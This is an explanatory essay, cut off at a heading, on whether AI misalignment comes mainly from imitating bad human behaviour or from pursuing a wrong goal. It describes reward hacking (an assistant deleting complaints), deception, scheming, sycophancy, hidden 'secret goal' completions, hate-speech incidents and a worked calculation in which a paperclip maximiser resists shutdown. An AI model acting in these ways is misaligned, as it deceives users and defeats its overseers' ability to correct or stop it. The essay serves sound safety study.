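# AI That Copies Bad Human Behaviour and AI That Pursues the Wrong Goal: Is Only One a Serious Risk?

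## The two threats, and how AI models acquire their behaviour

A misaligned AI system acts on aims or dispositions that its developers and users did not want, which is different from lacking skill. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, illustrates the difference with a rudimentary chess program that loses to mediocre opponents but still plays to win, as its designer intended. A strong program that lost on purpose would be misaligned.

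People who worry about misalignment in powerful AI systems picture the danger in two ways. Some worry that AI may copy bad human behaviour, because today's systems learn from an enormous record of human writing, including its deceit and cruelty. Others worry that a capable system may pursue a goal nobody wanted. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence that turns all available matter into paperclips because its goal is to make them. Some people on each side hold that theirs is the only serious risk. To judge that claim, a reader needs to know how developers train these systems and which of several things the claim could mean.

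### Two office assistants

Imagine a company that sells gas heaters and runs two AI assistants.

The first assistant answers customers' questions. Its training text included thousands of chat logs from salespeople, many of whom told hesitant customers that only two heaters were left when the warehouse was full. When a customer writes that she would like to think it over until Friday, the assistant replies that only two heaters are left. It is imitating the salespeople in those logs, and nobody rewarded it for making sales.

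The second assistant manages the complaints inbox. Every evening its developers score it by the number of complaints still open, and fewer is better. They expected it to arrange repairs and refunds, but deleting a complaint lowers the count just as much as a refund does and takes a second instead of days. Over many rounds of training, the assistant learns to delete complaints, though no clerk ever showed it how.

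The two assistants need different repairs, although a manager who looked only at the angry customers might see one problem. The developers would start with the chat logs to fix the sales assistant and with the score to fix the complaints assistant.

### Pretraining: predicting what people wrote

Both assistants run on a large language model, a neural network with up to trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers feed data through the network and repeatedly adjust the parameters to bring its outputs closer to the ones they want, rather than writing rules for its behaviour. In a 2026 essay on why AI may not do what people want, Benjamin Todd remarks that developers grow such a system more than they build it.

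The first stage is pretraining. The model receives the beginning of a document, such as a news article or a forum thread, and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next word slightly more probable. The objective is to increase the sum of log *p*(next word | words so far) over the whole collection of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has had no training beyond pretraining.

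Predicting text well takes a good deal of understanding. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model cannot reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 without some grasp of multiplication. They also quote a short story completed by a base model, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been quietly pursuing it for months. David gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, the model has to represent what David wants and what Linda does not know. Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, use "persona" for each character, human or fictional, that a model learns to simulate in this way.

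Pretraining is therefore a form of imitative learning, in which the model learns to do what the people in the training data would have done in the same situation. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes this data as "human cultural traces" and contrasts it with what a system learns by interacting with the world. The sales assistant's failure can arise at this stage, because training rewards accurate prediction of dishonest people as well as honest ones. If the model predicted honest replies from a dishonest salesperson, its predictions would match the logs less closely, and training would correct it.

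### Post-training: examples, then rewards

A base model makes a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are a common kind of document. Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this stage as drawing out behaviour such as following instructions.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard steps for training a model with human feedback. Developers first show the model good answers to sample requests and train it to produce similar ones, which is called supervised fine-tuning. This is still imitative learning, but from a smaller and better chosen set of examples. Next, the model writes several answers to each request, people rank them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the ranking. Finally, developers train the first model to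 write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

That last step is reinforcement learning, which makes whatever behaviour scored well more likely, whether or not a human ever showed it. For mathematics and programming, the score can come from software that checks the result rather than from human preferences. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that developers often skip training on human preferences for this kind of work. Rewards have also come to matter more. The *International AI Safety Report* found that earlier gains in capability had come largely from bigger models and more pretraining, but that since January 2025 they had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use.

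Suppose that early in training the complaints assistant deletes 2 complaints in every 100 and handles the rest properly. Deleting a complaint always closes it by evening, while proper handling does so only half the time, so deletion earns a higher average score. The training procedure therefore strengthens whatever computations in the network led to deletion. The assistant then deletes slightly more often, which gives the procedure more deletions to reinforce. Training now pushes up E[*R*], the average reward *R* over the model's own outputs. Pretraining measured the model against text that people had written, but this stage uses only the score, so the developers' intention affects training only as far as they managed to build it into *R*.

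The score based on open complaints is a misspecified objective, meaning that it differs from what its designers wanted. Deleting complaints is a simple case of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. An AI model can also learn the wrong goal from a sound score. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Todd makes the general point that developers can reward only behaviour that looks right to them, not the motive they hope for.

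The sales assistant mainly illustrates pretraining and the complaints assistant reinforcement learning, but pretraining may have contributed to the second case too. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen attempts that the model already makes, which is why *What Broke & Why* calls it "a sculptor, not a source". The complaints assistant had to delete something once before training could reward deletion, and that first deletion may have come from chance or from a story in its pretraining data about a clerk who cleared a desk that way.

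The sculptor image doesn't always fit, because reinforcement learning can also build goal-directed skill starting from random moves. Marks and colleagues cite networks that started from random parameters and reached superhuman play at chess and Go without learning from human games. It is less clear how much reinforcement learning adds to a language model already trained on internet text. Marks and colleagues report one study in which models had difficulty learning unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to acquire chess skill they had previously lacked.

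Reward can also produce the sales assistant's fault. Todd describes how OpenAI's GPT-4o lavishly praised a writer's essays that it could not open, and supposes that it had learned to flatter because human raters preferred flattery. A lie to a customer may therefore come from either imitation or reward. Post-training also does not erase everything a model learned in pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that tendencies from pretraining still influenced models after two further stages of training. Marks and colleagues make a stronger claim in their persona selection model, the hypothesis that post-training mainly selects and refines one of the personas learned in pretraining.

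### Where a disposition comes from, and what form it takes

Arguments about the two threats often confuse where a bad disposition comes from with what form it takes. The disposition can come from human examples or from reward. It can take the form of a habit that certain circumstances trigger and that stops when they change, or of a persistent goal.

"Goal" needs a modest definition if it is to apply to machines. For Dung, a system has a goal when ascribing one helps to predict, understand or control its behaviour. This is typically the case when the system aims for some state in many different situations and maintains it despite disturbances. The definition doesn't imply that the system is conscious. It also suggests a way to tell a goal from a habit. If the heater company removes the delete button and the complaints assistant goes back to arranging refunds, deletion was a habit. But if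 the assistant starts marking complaints as duplicates, and then takes the complaint form off the website when the company stops that too, it has the goal of keeping the complaint count low.

It is tempting to pair human examples with habits and rewards with goals. All four combinations are possible.

| Source | Passing habit | Persistent goal |
|---|---|---|
| Human examples | The sales assistant claims that stock is low whenever a customer hesitates, as the salespeople in its training text did. | An assistant whose training text was full of ambitious deputies works for months to take over its manager's job. |
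| Reward | The complaints assistant deletes complaints when it sees the button, and otherwise does its job. | The complaints assistant keeps the count low by any means available, and finds a new one when the company blocks the old. |

The ambitious deputy is the easiest case to overlook. Human writing is full of characters who pursue an end for years, and David, who manoeuvres quietly for months, is a small example. A model that can simulate David has learned something about how a person hides a plan and waits. Stories about machines supply goals as well. Marks and colleagues gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 the opening of a train of thought in which it reminded itself not to reveal its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this aim, and trace it to fiction about AI. The experiment is good evidence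 about where the content of a goal can come from, but poor evidence that the model had this goal, because the opening words already presupposed a secret one.

Two 2026 essays from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, bear on the lower row of the table. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April, attributes present misbehaviour mainly to poor rewards for tasks that are hard to check. It explains the misbehaviour by drives and rules of thumb rather than a coherent goal, so this is a case of reward producing habits. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes misbehaviour that is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles a motive to do well in training and tests, which would put it nearer to a persistent goal. Both essays interpret behaviour that could be read in other ways.

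The categories in the table are less distinct than they look. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, treats habit and goal as the ends of a continuous scale. Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, falls somewhere in the middle. On the essay's account, it schemed to protect animal welfare in some settings and harmlessness in others, and rarely schemed outside them. Imitation and reward also combine to shape behaviour. The essay compares imitation to a prior in statistics, the starting odds that reward then updates. Many current models never take up shortcuts that would have earned reward, because they never tried them during training. The more reinforcement learning a model undergoes, the less its starting odds should matter.

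### What "the only serious risk" could mean

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but have lost control of the world for good. In this report, "serious" has a wider meaning. A risk is serious if it could credibly lead to catastrophe, meaning death or social breakdown on a very large scale, whether or not humanity could later recover.

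Neither office assistant comes near that threshold. A disposition is dangerous on that scale only in a system with the skill and access to do great damage, so the *International AI Safety Report* separately examines a system's capabilities, its propensity to use them against human intentions, and the setting in which people deploy it. The two views differ mainly on propensity. The United Nations panel wrote in July 2026 that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will not violate their instructions, and that evidence of violations was accumulating.

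Someone who calls one threat "the only serious risk" may mean that it is more likely to occur, that it would do more harm if it occurred, or that it is the only one worth working on. One of these claims can be true without the others, even at the heater company. The sales assistant may lie a hundred times a day and cost each customer a few pounds, while the complaints assistant may delete a single message in which a customer reports that her heater leaks carbon monoxide.

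Experts also assess the two threats differently. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a November 2025 essay, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, distinguished three routes to catastrophe. At the start of 2024, Hubinger had put the chance of catastrophe at 5 to 10% from pretraining alone, 10 to 15% from reinforcement learning that inadvertently selects a bad persona, and 20 to 25% from large amounts of reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world. By November 2025, Hubinger had lowered the first estimate to 1 to 5%. Hubinger wrote that bad personas had been the main problem in practice so far, but that the problem of long tasks remained the most worrying, although developers had hardly encountered it. These are one researcher's estimates, and the routes do not exactly match the two threats, since the persona route involves both human examples and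 reward. But they show that a person can, without contradiction, consider one problem more common and another more dangerous.

Whether a threat deserves work depends on how likely it is, how much harm it would do, and how much the work would reduce it. Dung observes that people sensibly insure a house against fire, although a fire is very unlikely, because the loss would be so great. Showing that one threat is larger therefore doesn't show that it is the only one worth working on. The other would also have to be negligible, impossible to reduce, or dealt with by work on the first.

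## The view that bad human examples are the real danger

The argument for this view begins with pretraining, which teaches a model to predict dishonest people as well as honest ones. The understanding of people that lets a model continue a swindler's letter would also help an honest assistant write a tactful letter or spot a fraud. So developers who want a model that understands people also get one that can predict how they deceive, bully and scheme, and they rely on later training to stop it from behaving that way itself.

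A deceitful chatbot is only a nuisance, so the argument for catastrophe also depends on scale. An ambitious clerk can scheme in only one office during working hours, while a model with the same disposition could run as thousands of copies, in every company that had bought it, with access to email, money and software. It would also have read more about how people have seized power than any human conspirator ever has.

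The training text also includes stories about AIs, many of them villains, and post-training teaches a model that it is playing an AI. Marks and colleagues name HAL 9000 and the Terminator as bad role models. They report that assistants early in post-training sometimes say they want to take over the world and make as many paperclips as possible.

### Who defends it, and in what form

The best-known public advocate of this view is Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google's experimental lab, Google X, and the author of the 2021 book *Scary Smart*. In an interview with Daily Maverick (2021), he described AI systems as "infants, learning from their parents", called the parents aggressive, rude and arrogant, and predicted that AI would magnify their faults.

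Gawdat told the journalist Hugo Rifkind that the idea came from a room at Google X where robot arms were learning to pick up children's toys. They fumbled for weeks, until one arm picked up a yellow ball. The next day all of them could do it, and two days later they could pick up anything. Gawdat concluded that the machines were children, only much faster, and that they were observing us. He thinks that people are raising them badly, by using them for selling, gambling, spying and killing, and that this will turn them into "absolute supervillains". His remedy is for people to treat each other better, especially on social media. Rifkind doubted that everyone could change if the few thousand people who direct AI could not. Gawdat replied that changing everyone was no easier, but that it was the only way.

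The robot arms are an odd example to base this view on, because arms that fumble for weeks until one succeeds seem to learn from practice rather than from watching people. The remedy also has a weakness, since better manners from now on would change only the newest part of the text that developers train on, which people have written over many years.

"The only way" is also a claim about the remedy. When discussing the risk itself, Gawdat sometimes describes the other threat, an AI that pursues the wrong goal. He told Thought Economics that an AI working on climate change without our interests at heart would begin by getting rid of humans, which is the paperclip maximiser scenario with a nobler goal. An AI that loved its "Mummy and Daddy" would look for a way to keep them. In *Mo Gawdat on the unstoppable growth of artificial intelligence*, an extract for his publisher, he worries that AI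 may be "biased and blinded by what it measures", which is close to the problem of a misspecified objective.

Gawdat's position makes sense if an AI's upbringing decides whether its goal becomes lethal. The danger of a wrong goal would then depend on the danger of bad examples, and good examples would deal with both. This is the nearest thing to a defence of the claim that bad human examples are the only serious risk. It relies heavily on comparing AI to children, who are born with a capacity for affection that good parents can develop. Nobody has shown that a language model acquires anything equivalent from reading about kind people.

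No AI researcher appears to argue in print that bad human examples are the only serious danger. There is serious support for the weaker claim that human examples, real and fictional, are the main source of an AI assistant's dispositions, including any dangerous ones. Someone can accept this and still consider reward the greater danger. Marks and colleagues come closest to making the weaker claim.

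### How the persona selection model works

The persona selection model offers a mechanism for the weaker claim. During pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many personas. Given the start of a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", it in effect assigns odds to the kinds of character the Assistant might be, such as helpful, rude, sarcastic or manipulative.

Post-training then changes the odds. Each training example pairs a request *x* with a reply *y*. Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that reply, and predict that training on it will make the Assistant more like that character. In its strictest form, the idea is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising odds in the light of evidence:

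P(persona | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(persona) × P(*y* | *x*, persona)

After training on a reply, the probability of a persona is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by the chance that such a character would have given that reply. Marks and colleagues consider this strict rule somewhat too strong for the evidence, but it can help predict which personas training will make more likely.

Suppose the heater company's model initially gives a 70% chance that the Assistant is an honest clerk and a 30% chance that it is a pushy salesperson. The developers then mistakenly include one of the old chat logs, in which the seller falsely claims that only two heaters are left, among their examples of good answers. An honest clerk might write that once in 100 times, and a pushy salesperson half the time. Multiplying each starting probability by these rates gives 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 for the clerk and 0.3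 × 0.5 = 0.15 for the salesperson. The probability of the pushy salesperson therefore rises to 0.15 ÷ (0.007 + 0.15), or about 96%. Real training shifts the probabilities in the same direction, but in much smaller steps.

A pushy salesperson also leaves the delivery charge until the last page and recommends a heater twice the size the room needs. The model may start doing these things although nothing in the example mentioned them. Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment this way, arguing that training on one narrow kind of misbehaviour leads to broad misbehaviour because the same sort of person tends to do both.

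After post-training, the way to predict the assistant's behaviour is to ask what its character would do. But the character can still shift during use. Marks and colleagues cite research in which a company's instructions, or examples earlier in a conversation, strengthened traits such as "evil" and sycophancy inside the model, much as training did.

The hypothesis's main prediction about danger is that if an assistant's character comes from people and stories, its dangerous behaviour should look familiar and arise from traits such as ambition, megalomania, paranoia or resentment. Marks and colleagues discuss resentment most fully. A model may represent the Assistant as a being that has had to do menial work it never agreed to. In human writing, people in that position often bear a grudge, and some take revenge, so the model may make the Assistant sabotage its developer. Marks and colleagues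 therefore recommend treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does.

The prediction is partly reassuring, because investigators who expect familiar vices know what to look for. They also have a huge number of examples of human deceit, which they can use to study how a model represents deception internally.

Some of the best evidence for the hypothesis is behaviour that no sensible reward would have taught but that has an obvious source in human writing. While playing Pokémon, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

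Researchers have also found patterns inside models that became active when a model processed text about people being sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. When they strengthened one of these patterns, the assistant began to show the trait. The assistant's vices therefore seem to rely on the same patterns that represent vices in human characters. Marks and colleagues caution that patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to find than patterns that post-training created, in which case this evidence makes the hypothesis look better than it is.

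They leave open whether personas explain all of a model's goal-directed behaviour, and they think it plausible that the hypothesis will become much less useful as post-training grows.

### Secret goals and paperclips

The most striking example of a model borrowing from fiction comes from Claude Opus 4. When Marks and colleagues asked it what made it different from other AI assistants, it completed a thought about its secret goal with "making paperclips". It then reasoned that nobody could detect this goal as long as it avoided the subject, and gave the user an ordinary, harmless answer.

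One completion is weak evidence of how often this happens. In *What secret goals does Claude think it has?*, an outside experimenter used the same question and opening words to produce 100 completions from Claude Opus 4 and 100 from its successor, Claude Opus 4.5. Claude then sorted the answers into categories, so the boundaries between them are rough.

| Kind of secret goal | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Example |
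|---|---|---|---|
| Silly or absurd | 26% | 3% | Turning things into cheese |
| Helpful or benevolent | 15% | 5% | Making humans love each other |
| Paperclips | 13% | 18% | Maximising paperclip production at all costs |
| World domination or harm | 10% | 10% | Taking over the world |
| Manipulation or power | 8% | 38% | Making users dependent on the model |
| Sycophancy or trust | 5% | 6% | Making people love the model |
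| Self-preservation | 4% | 2% | Surviving and proliferating |
| Other | 19% | 18% | Converting users to Catholicism |

A model with one settled goal would probably name it repeatedly, or hide it and name something else. These answers include cheese, Catholicism, a space colony on Pluto and finding a girlfriend, as you would expect if the model were completing a story about an AI with a secret. Paperclips keep appearing because they are the standard secret in such stories. The test cannot prove that a model has no hidden goal, since a model that had one would have good reason not to reveal it.

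The gap between 13% and 18% for paperclips could easily be chance in samples of this size. The rise in manipulation and power from 8% to 38% is too large for that and looks worrying. But Opus 4.5 also took back what it had written in 58% of its completions, compared with 4% for Opus 4. Sometimes it objected, correctly in the case of the opening words, that somebody else had inserted the thought.

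Several commenters on the results thought the model was joking. One pointed out that absurd answers were the largest group for Opus 4, and that the paperclip answers were also absurd. Another suspected that the model had recognised that it was being tested. When a commenter ran the experiment on the older Claude 3 Opus, most of the goals involved power or world domination, and by one count the model said it was kidding in 40% of the completions.

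If the model was joking, a real paperclip goal is even less likely, but the joke fits the idea that models imitate people. Many people would also joke if asked to finish a sentence about their secret goal. A model that plays the villain as a joke while it controls a company's bank account can still lose the company's money.

### Tay and Grok

Bad human examples in their data were only part of the reason two chatbots began producing hate speech in public.

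Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft promised on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours. By then, Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Two days after the launch, the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for the offensive tweets (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

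Lee blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but did not explain how the attack worked. PCWorld reported a widespread belief that users had told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay had both repeated their phrases and added them to its vocabulary. If so, some of the worst tweets were just users' own words repeated back, and the main mistake was a design that let strangers dictate what the chatbot said. Tay also came years before today's language models, so it is weak evidence about them.

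Grok, a modern language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a much closer match. It answers users on Musk's social network X. On 8 July 2025, a user asked it which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with what it had been calling anti-white hate, and Grok named Adolf Hitler. It also embraced the name "MechaHitler" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

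xAI had just changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives along with each user's message. A new line told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Todd dates the recorded change to 7 July, and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed the line on the day of the posts.

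When xAI apologised, it blamed outdated code that had been active for 16 hours and described the fault as "independent of the underlying language model" (quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). In a statement reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison (2025), Grok's account blamed three instructions: to be blunt and not worry about offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. According to the statement, these instructions led Grok to put engagement above its values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. Todd points out that this could create a feedback loop, with each extreme post inviting another.

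Musk instead blamed what the underlying model had learned. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", as Maginative quotes him. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the posts did not surprise him, because such models begin with unfiltered online data.

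The two explanations are compatible. The instructions explain the timing, since the behaviour appeared when they took effect and xAI could stop it without training a new model. But none of the three lines mentioned Hitler or Jews. That content had to come from what Grok had learned, which included posts on X, or from the threads it was answering. According to the persona selection model, telling Grok to be blunt, match other users and sound human would have made it more likely to act like one kind of X user it could already imitate.

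In an earlier failure, the prompt supplied the subject of the behaviour as well as triggering it. In May 2025 Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about baseball and taxes. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

The July episode therefore supports the claim that bad human examples are a danger, but not the claim that they are the only serious one. Todd treats it as a failure to specify the goal well, because nobody at xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler, but the company could not foresee what its instructions would produce. Telling a chatbot to be engaging has the same flaw as scoring the complaints assistant by how many complaints are open, because a chatbot can be engaging by writing hateful replies.

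### Mistakes that no human makes

If models mainly imitate people, their mistakes should look human, but some do not. Models that can do advanced mathematics have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and have miscounted the Rs in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out in its private reasoning that this was correct, but told the user it was incorrect, then apologised and changed its answer.

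Marks and colleagues reply by comparing the model to a novelist whose character says that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may want the character to be wrong or may not know the right figure, but is trying to portray a character either way. The line would stop being a portrayal only if it served some other purpose, such as sending a coded message in the digits. They think that a model's strange errors are usually like the ignorant novelist's. The model is trying to portray a knowledgeable assistant, but it cannot count the letters. For the contradictory sum, they guess that the model had learned two incompatible things about its character, that it is knowledgeable and that it answers "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic.

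The reply works well for the miscounted letters, because they show a lack of skill, like the moves of a bad chess program that still plays to win, and reveal nothing about what the assistant is trying to do. It is less convincing as a general defence, because almost any strange behaviour could count as a poor performance of a human-like character. The reply is testable if it predicts that such errors should become rarer as models become more skilled. Strange behaviour that increased with skill would then be evidence against it.

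The reply also defends only a claim about intentions. Marks and colleagues describe strings of near-gibberish, found by automated search, that make some models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. They compare this to getting the novelist drunk, because the model still portrays the assistant, but badly. Even if they are right, the harmful answer comes from a fault in the model rather than from ambition or resentment, and someone looking only for familiar human vices would not have predicted it.

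## The view that a goal-directed optimiser is the real danger

The other view is about a machine that is very good at achieving its goal, when that goal gives no weight to people. Such a machine is a consequentialist system, meaning one that chooses actions by searching for those that lead to outcomes it prefers. It need not have any human vices, and its developers may have been kind people who trained it on data free of bad behaviour.

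The idea is older than today's language models. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential risk from AI, describes how researchers in the 2000s began to analyse future AI with decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice. The idea is best known from the work of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about advanced AI for more than twenty years.

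### Where the paperclips came from

The earliest confirmed mention of the paperclip machine is in a message Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians, a mailing list about future technology, on 11 March 2003. He referred in passing to a computational intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips, and did not present the idea as new. Bostrom presented a paper with the same example at a conference in Baden-Baden that opened on 28 July that year.

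Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) uses the paperclip example twice. The first use illustrates the claim that a superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary goal. In the second, well-meaning programmers give the machine its goal by making "a big mistake in designing its goal system", and it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

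It is unclear who thought of the example first. Yudkowsky's message came more than four months before the conference, but authors usually submit conference papers months in advance, so Bostrom may have written his at about the same time. The paper cites Yudkowsky on other subjects but credits nobody for the paperclips. Yudkowsky believes he wrote an even earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. Nobody seems to have produced it publicly.

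The two also tell different stories. In the one most readers know, somebody asks for paperclips and gets far too many. Yudkowsky said in 2018 that he had meant a different story, in which people lose control of what a superintelligence comes to value, and what it values most happens to be a tiny molecular structure shaped like a paperclip. Nobody in this version asks for paperclips, even by mistake. His 2003 remark was too brief to show which story he had in mind at the time.

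How to prevent the disaster depends on where the wrong goal came from. If developers specified the wrong objective, as the heater company did by counting open complaints, they need a better one. If training instilled the wrong goal, as it did in the game-playing agent that ignored the coin, even a perfect objective might not have helped. Researchers call the first a failure of outer alignment and the second a failure of inner alignment.

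Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely mainly on the second kind of failure in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose fourth chapter is called "You Don't Get What You Train For" (see the book's online *Resources for Chapter 4*). They expect a superintelligence, however it was trained, to have complicated preferences that nobody could predict and that would almost certainly conflict with ours. They are not forecasting paperclips in particular. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* explains that paperclips are used as the example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and the goal stirs no strong feelings.

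### Great intelligence with a pointless goal

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Under this orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom was answering many people's first reaction, which is that a machine clever enough to take over the world would be too clever to care about paperclips.

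A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve a goal, not wisdom or moral insight. He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long if it could alter itself.

An exchange on another mailing list shows how easily people assume a human purpose behind a machine's goal. Yudkowsky (2004) had argued that a machine could learn everything it needed for turning the world into paperclips while "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated". Keith Henson replied that once the machine thought about what paperclips were for, it might switch to plastic, then to report covers, and finally give up on fastening paper and make magnetic media. Henson's reply assumes that the machine's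 final goal is well-kept documents and that paperclips are only a means to it. A machine whose final goal is paperclips has no further purpose by which to judge them.

The same reasoning answers the objection that a superintelligence would understand what its makers meant. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an AI told to make people smile, which does so by tampering with their facial muscles. The AI knows that they wanted to be happy, but its goal is to produce smiles, and knowing what someone meant does not by itself make an agent care about it.

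Some philosophers think that moral truths exist and that anybody who fully understood them would want to act on them. Bostrom replies that a machine might plan very well and still lack whatever faculty it takes to understand them fully. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point with a fable in the book's online supplement *Orthogonality*. A species of intelligent birds has evolved to feel that a nest is correct only if it holds a prime number of stones. An alien that ignores the number of stones isn't trying to build correct nests, so it has not made a mistake in arithmetic that more intelligence would correct.

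### Why different goals lead to the same means

If a superintelligence could want almost anything, its behaviour might seem impossible to predict. Bostrom's second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that some of it is predictable anyway. Certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He lists five:

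- **Survival.** A machine that still exists tomorrow can go on working towards its goal.
- **Keeping its present goal.** If someone changes what it wants, it will stop making paperclips.
- **Better thinking.** A more intelligent machine makes better plans.
- **Better technology.** Better tools turn the same material into more of what it wants.
- **Resources.** Matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project.

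Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008, calling such tendencies "basic drives" that an advanced AI would have unless its designers counteracted them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file their tax returns without any urge to, for example, because not filing would interfere with other things they want.

Bostrom accepts that most of the five have exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain. One with reliable advisers might not need to become cleverer, and one whose rivals already held all the resources might gain nothing by trying to expand.

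The argument becomes more precise with a rule for making decisions. For each action *A*, the machine considers every way *W* that the world might turn out. It multiplies the value it places on *W* by the chance of *W* if it takes *A*, and adds up the results:

EU(*A*) = Σ P<sub>*A*</sub>(*W*) × U(*W*)

The sum is the expected utility of *A*, and the machine chooses the action with the highest expected utility. For the machine Yudkowsky describes in *Paperclip maximizer*, U is the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, counted over the lifetime of the universe.

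Suppose the machine's operators want to switch it off. If it lets them, there will be a million paperclips. If it resists, it has a 1 in 10 chance of escaping and making a billion, and otherwise all the paperclips are lost. Resisting has an expected value of 0.1 × 1,000,000,000, or 100 million paperclips, so it resists. It would accept a shutdown that led to more paperclips, so its resistance doesn't come from a fear of being switched off.

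The result depends heavily on how much the machine's goal requires. If the goal is only to have at least a million paperclips, letting the operators switch the machine off is certain to achieve it, while resisting has a one in ten chance. The machine therefore cooperates, even though its intelligence and the odds are the same as before.

### One million paperclips

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that asking for a fixed number might not solve the problem, because a machine whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips might still never stop. He had used the same reasoning in a footnote to his 2012 paper, where the machine had to make 32.

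Suppose an outcome is worth 1 to the machine if exactly one million paperclips exist, and 0 otherwise. When the machine finishes, it assigns a 99.9% probability to success. It might have miscounted, or its memory of making some of the paperclips might be false. Suppose also that each recount, with any needed repairs, removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk.

| Recounts so far | Expected utility of stopping now | Gain from one more recount |
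|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.0009 |
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.00009 |
| 2 | 0.99999 | 0.000009 |
| 3 | 0.999999 | 0.0000009 |

The gain shrinks tenfold each time but never reaches zero. Nothing else has any value to the machine, so it loses nothing by using electricity and metal or by covering farmland with counting equipment, and it never has a reason to stop. The argument depends on the machine being able to fix the mistakes a recount may reveal, because counting alone does not change how many paperclips there are.

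A small competing goal is enough to end the recounting. If each recount sets the machine back by 0.00001 on that goal, the first two are still worthwhile, but the third would gain only 0.000009, so the machine stops after two.

A time limit can also help, depending on how the goal is worded. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow imagines a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources first, because that would delay the milk. But after the delivery it could keep checking for ever that the milk had really arrived, since it would lose nothing by doing so. If it cared only about whether the milk arrived within ten minutes, nothing it did after that could help. A machine with a goal that repeats every year, such as making paperclips, has another reason for restraint, because seizing the planet to check this year's paperclips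 might provoke people into stopping next year's production.

These remedies work only if developers can choose the goal. If training instils a goal that nobody chose, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, the remedies offer much less protection, because nobody will have given that goal a deadline.

### The four premises

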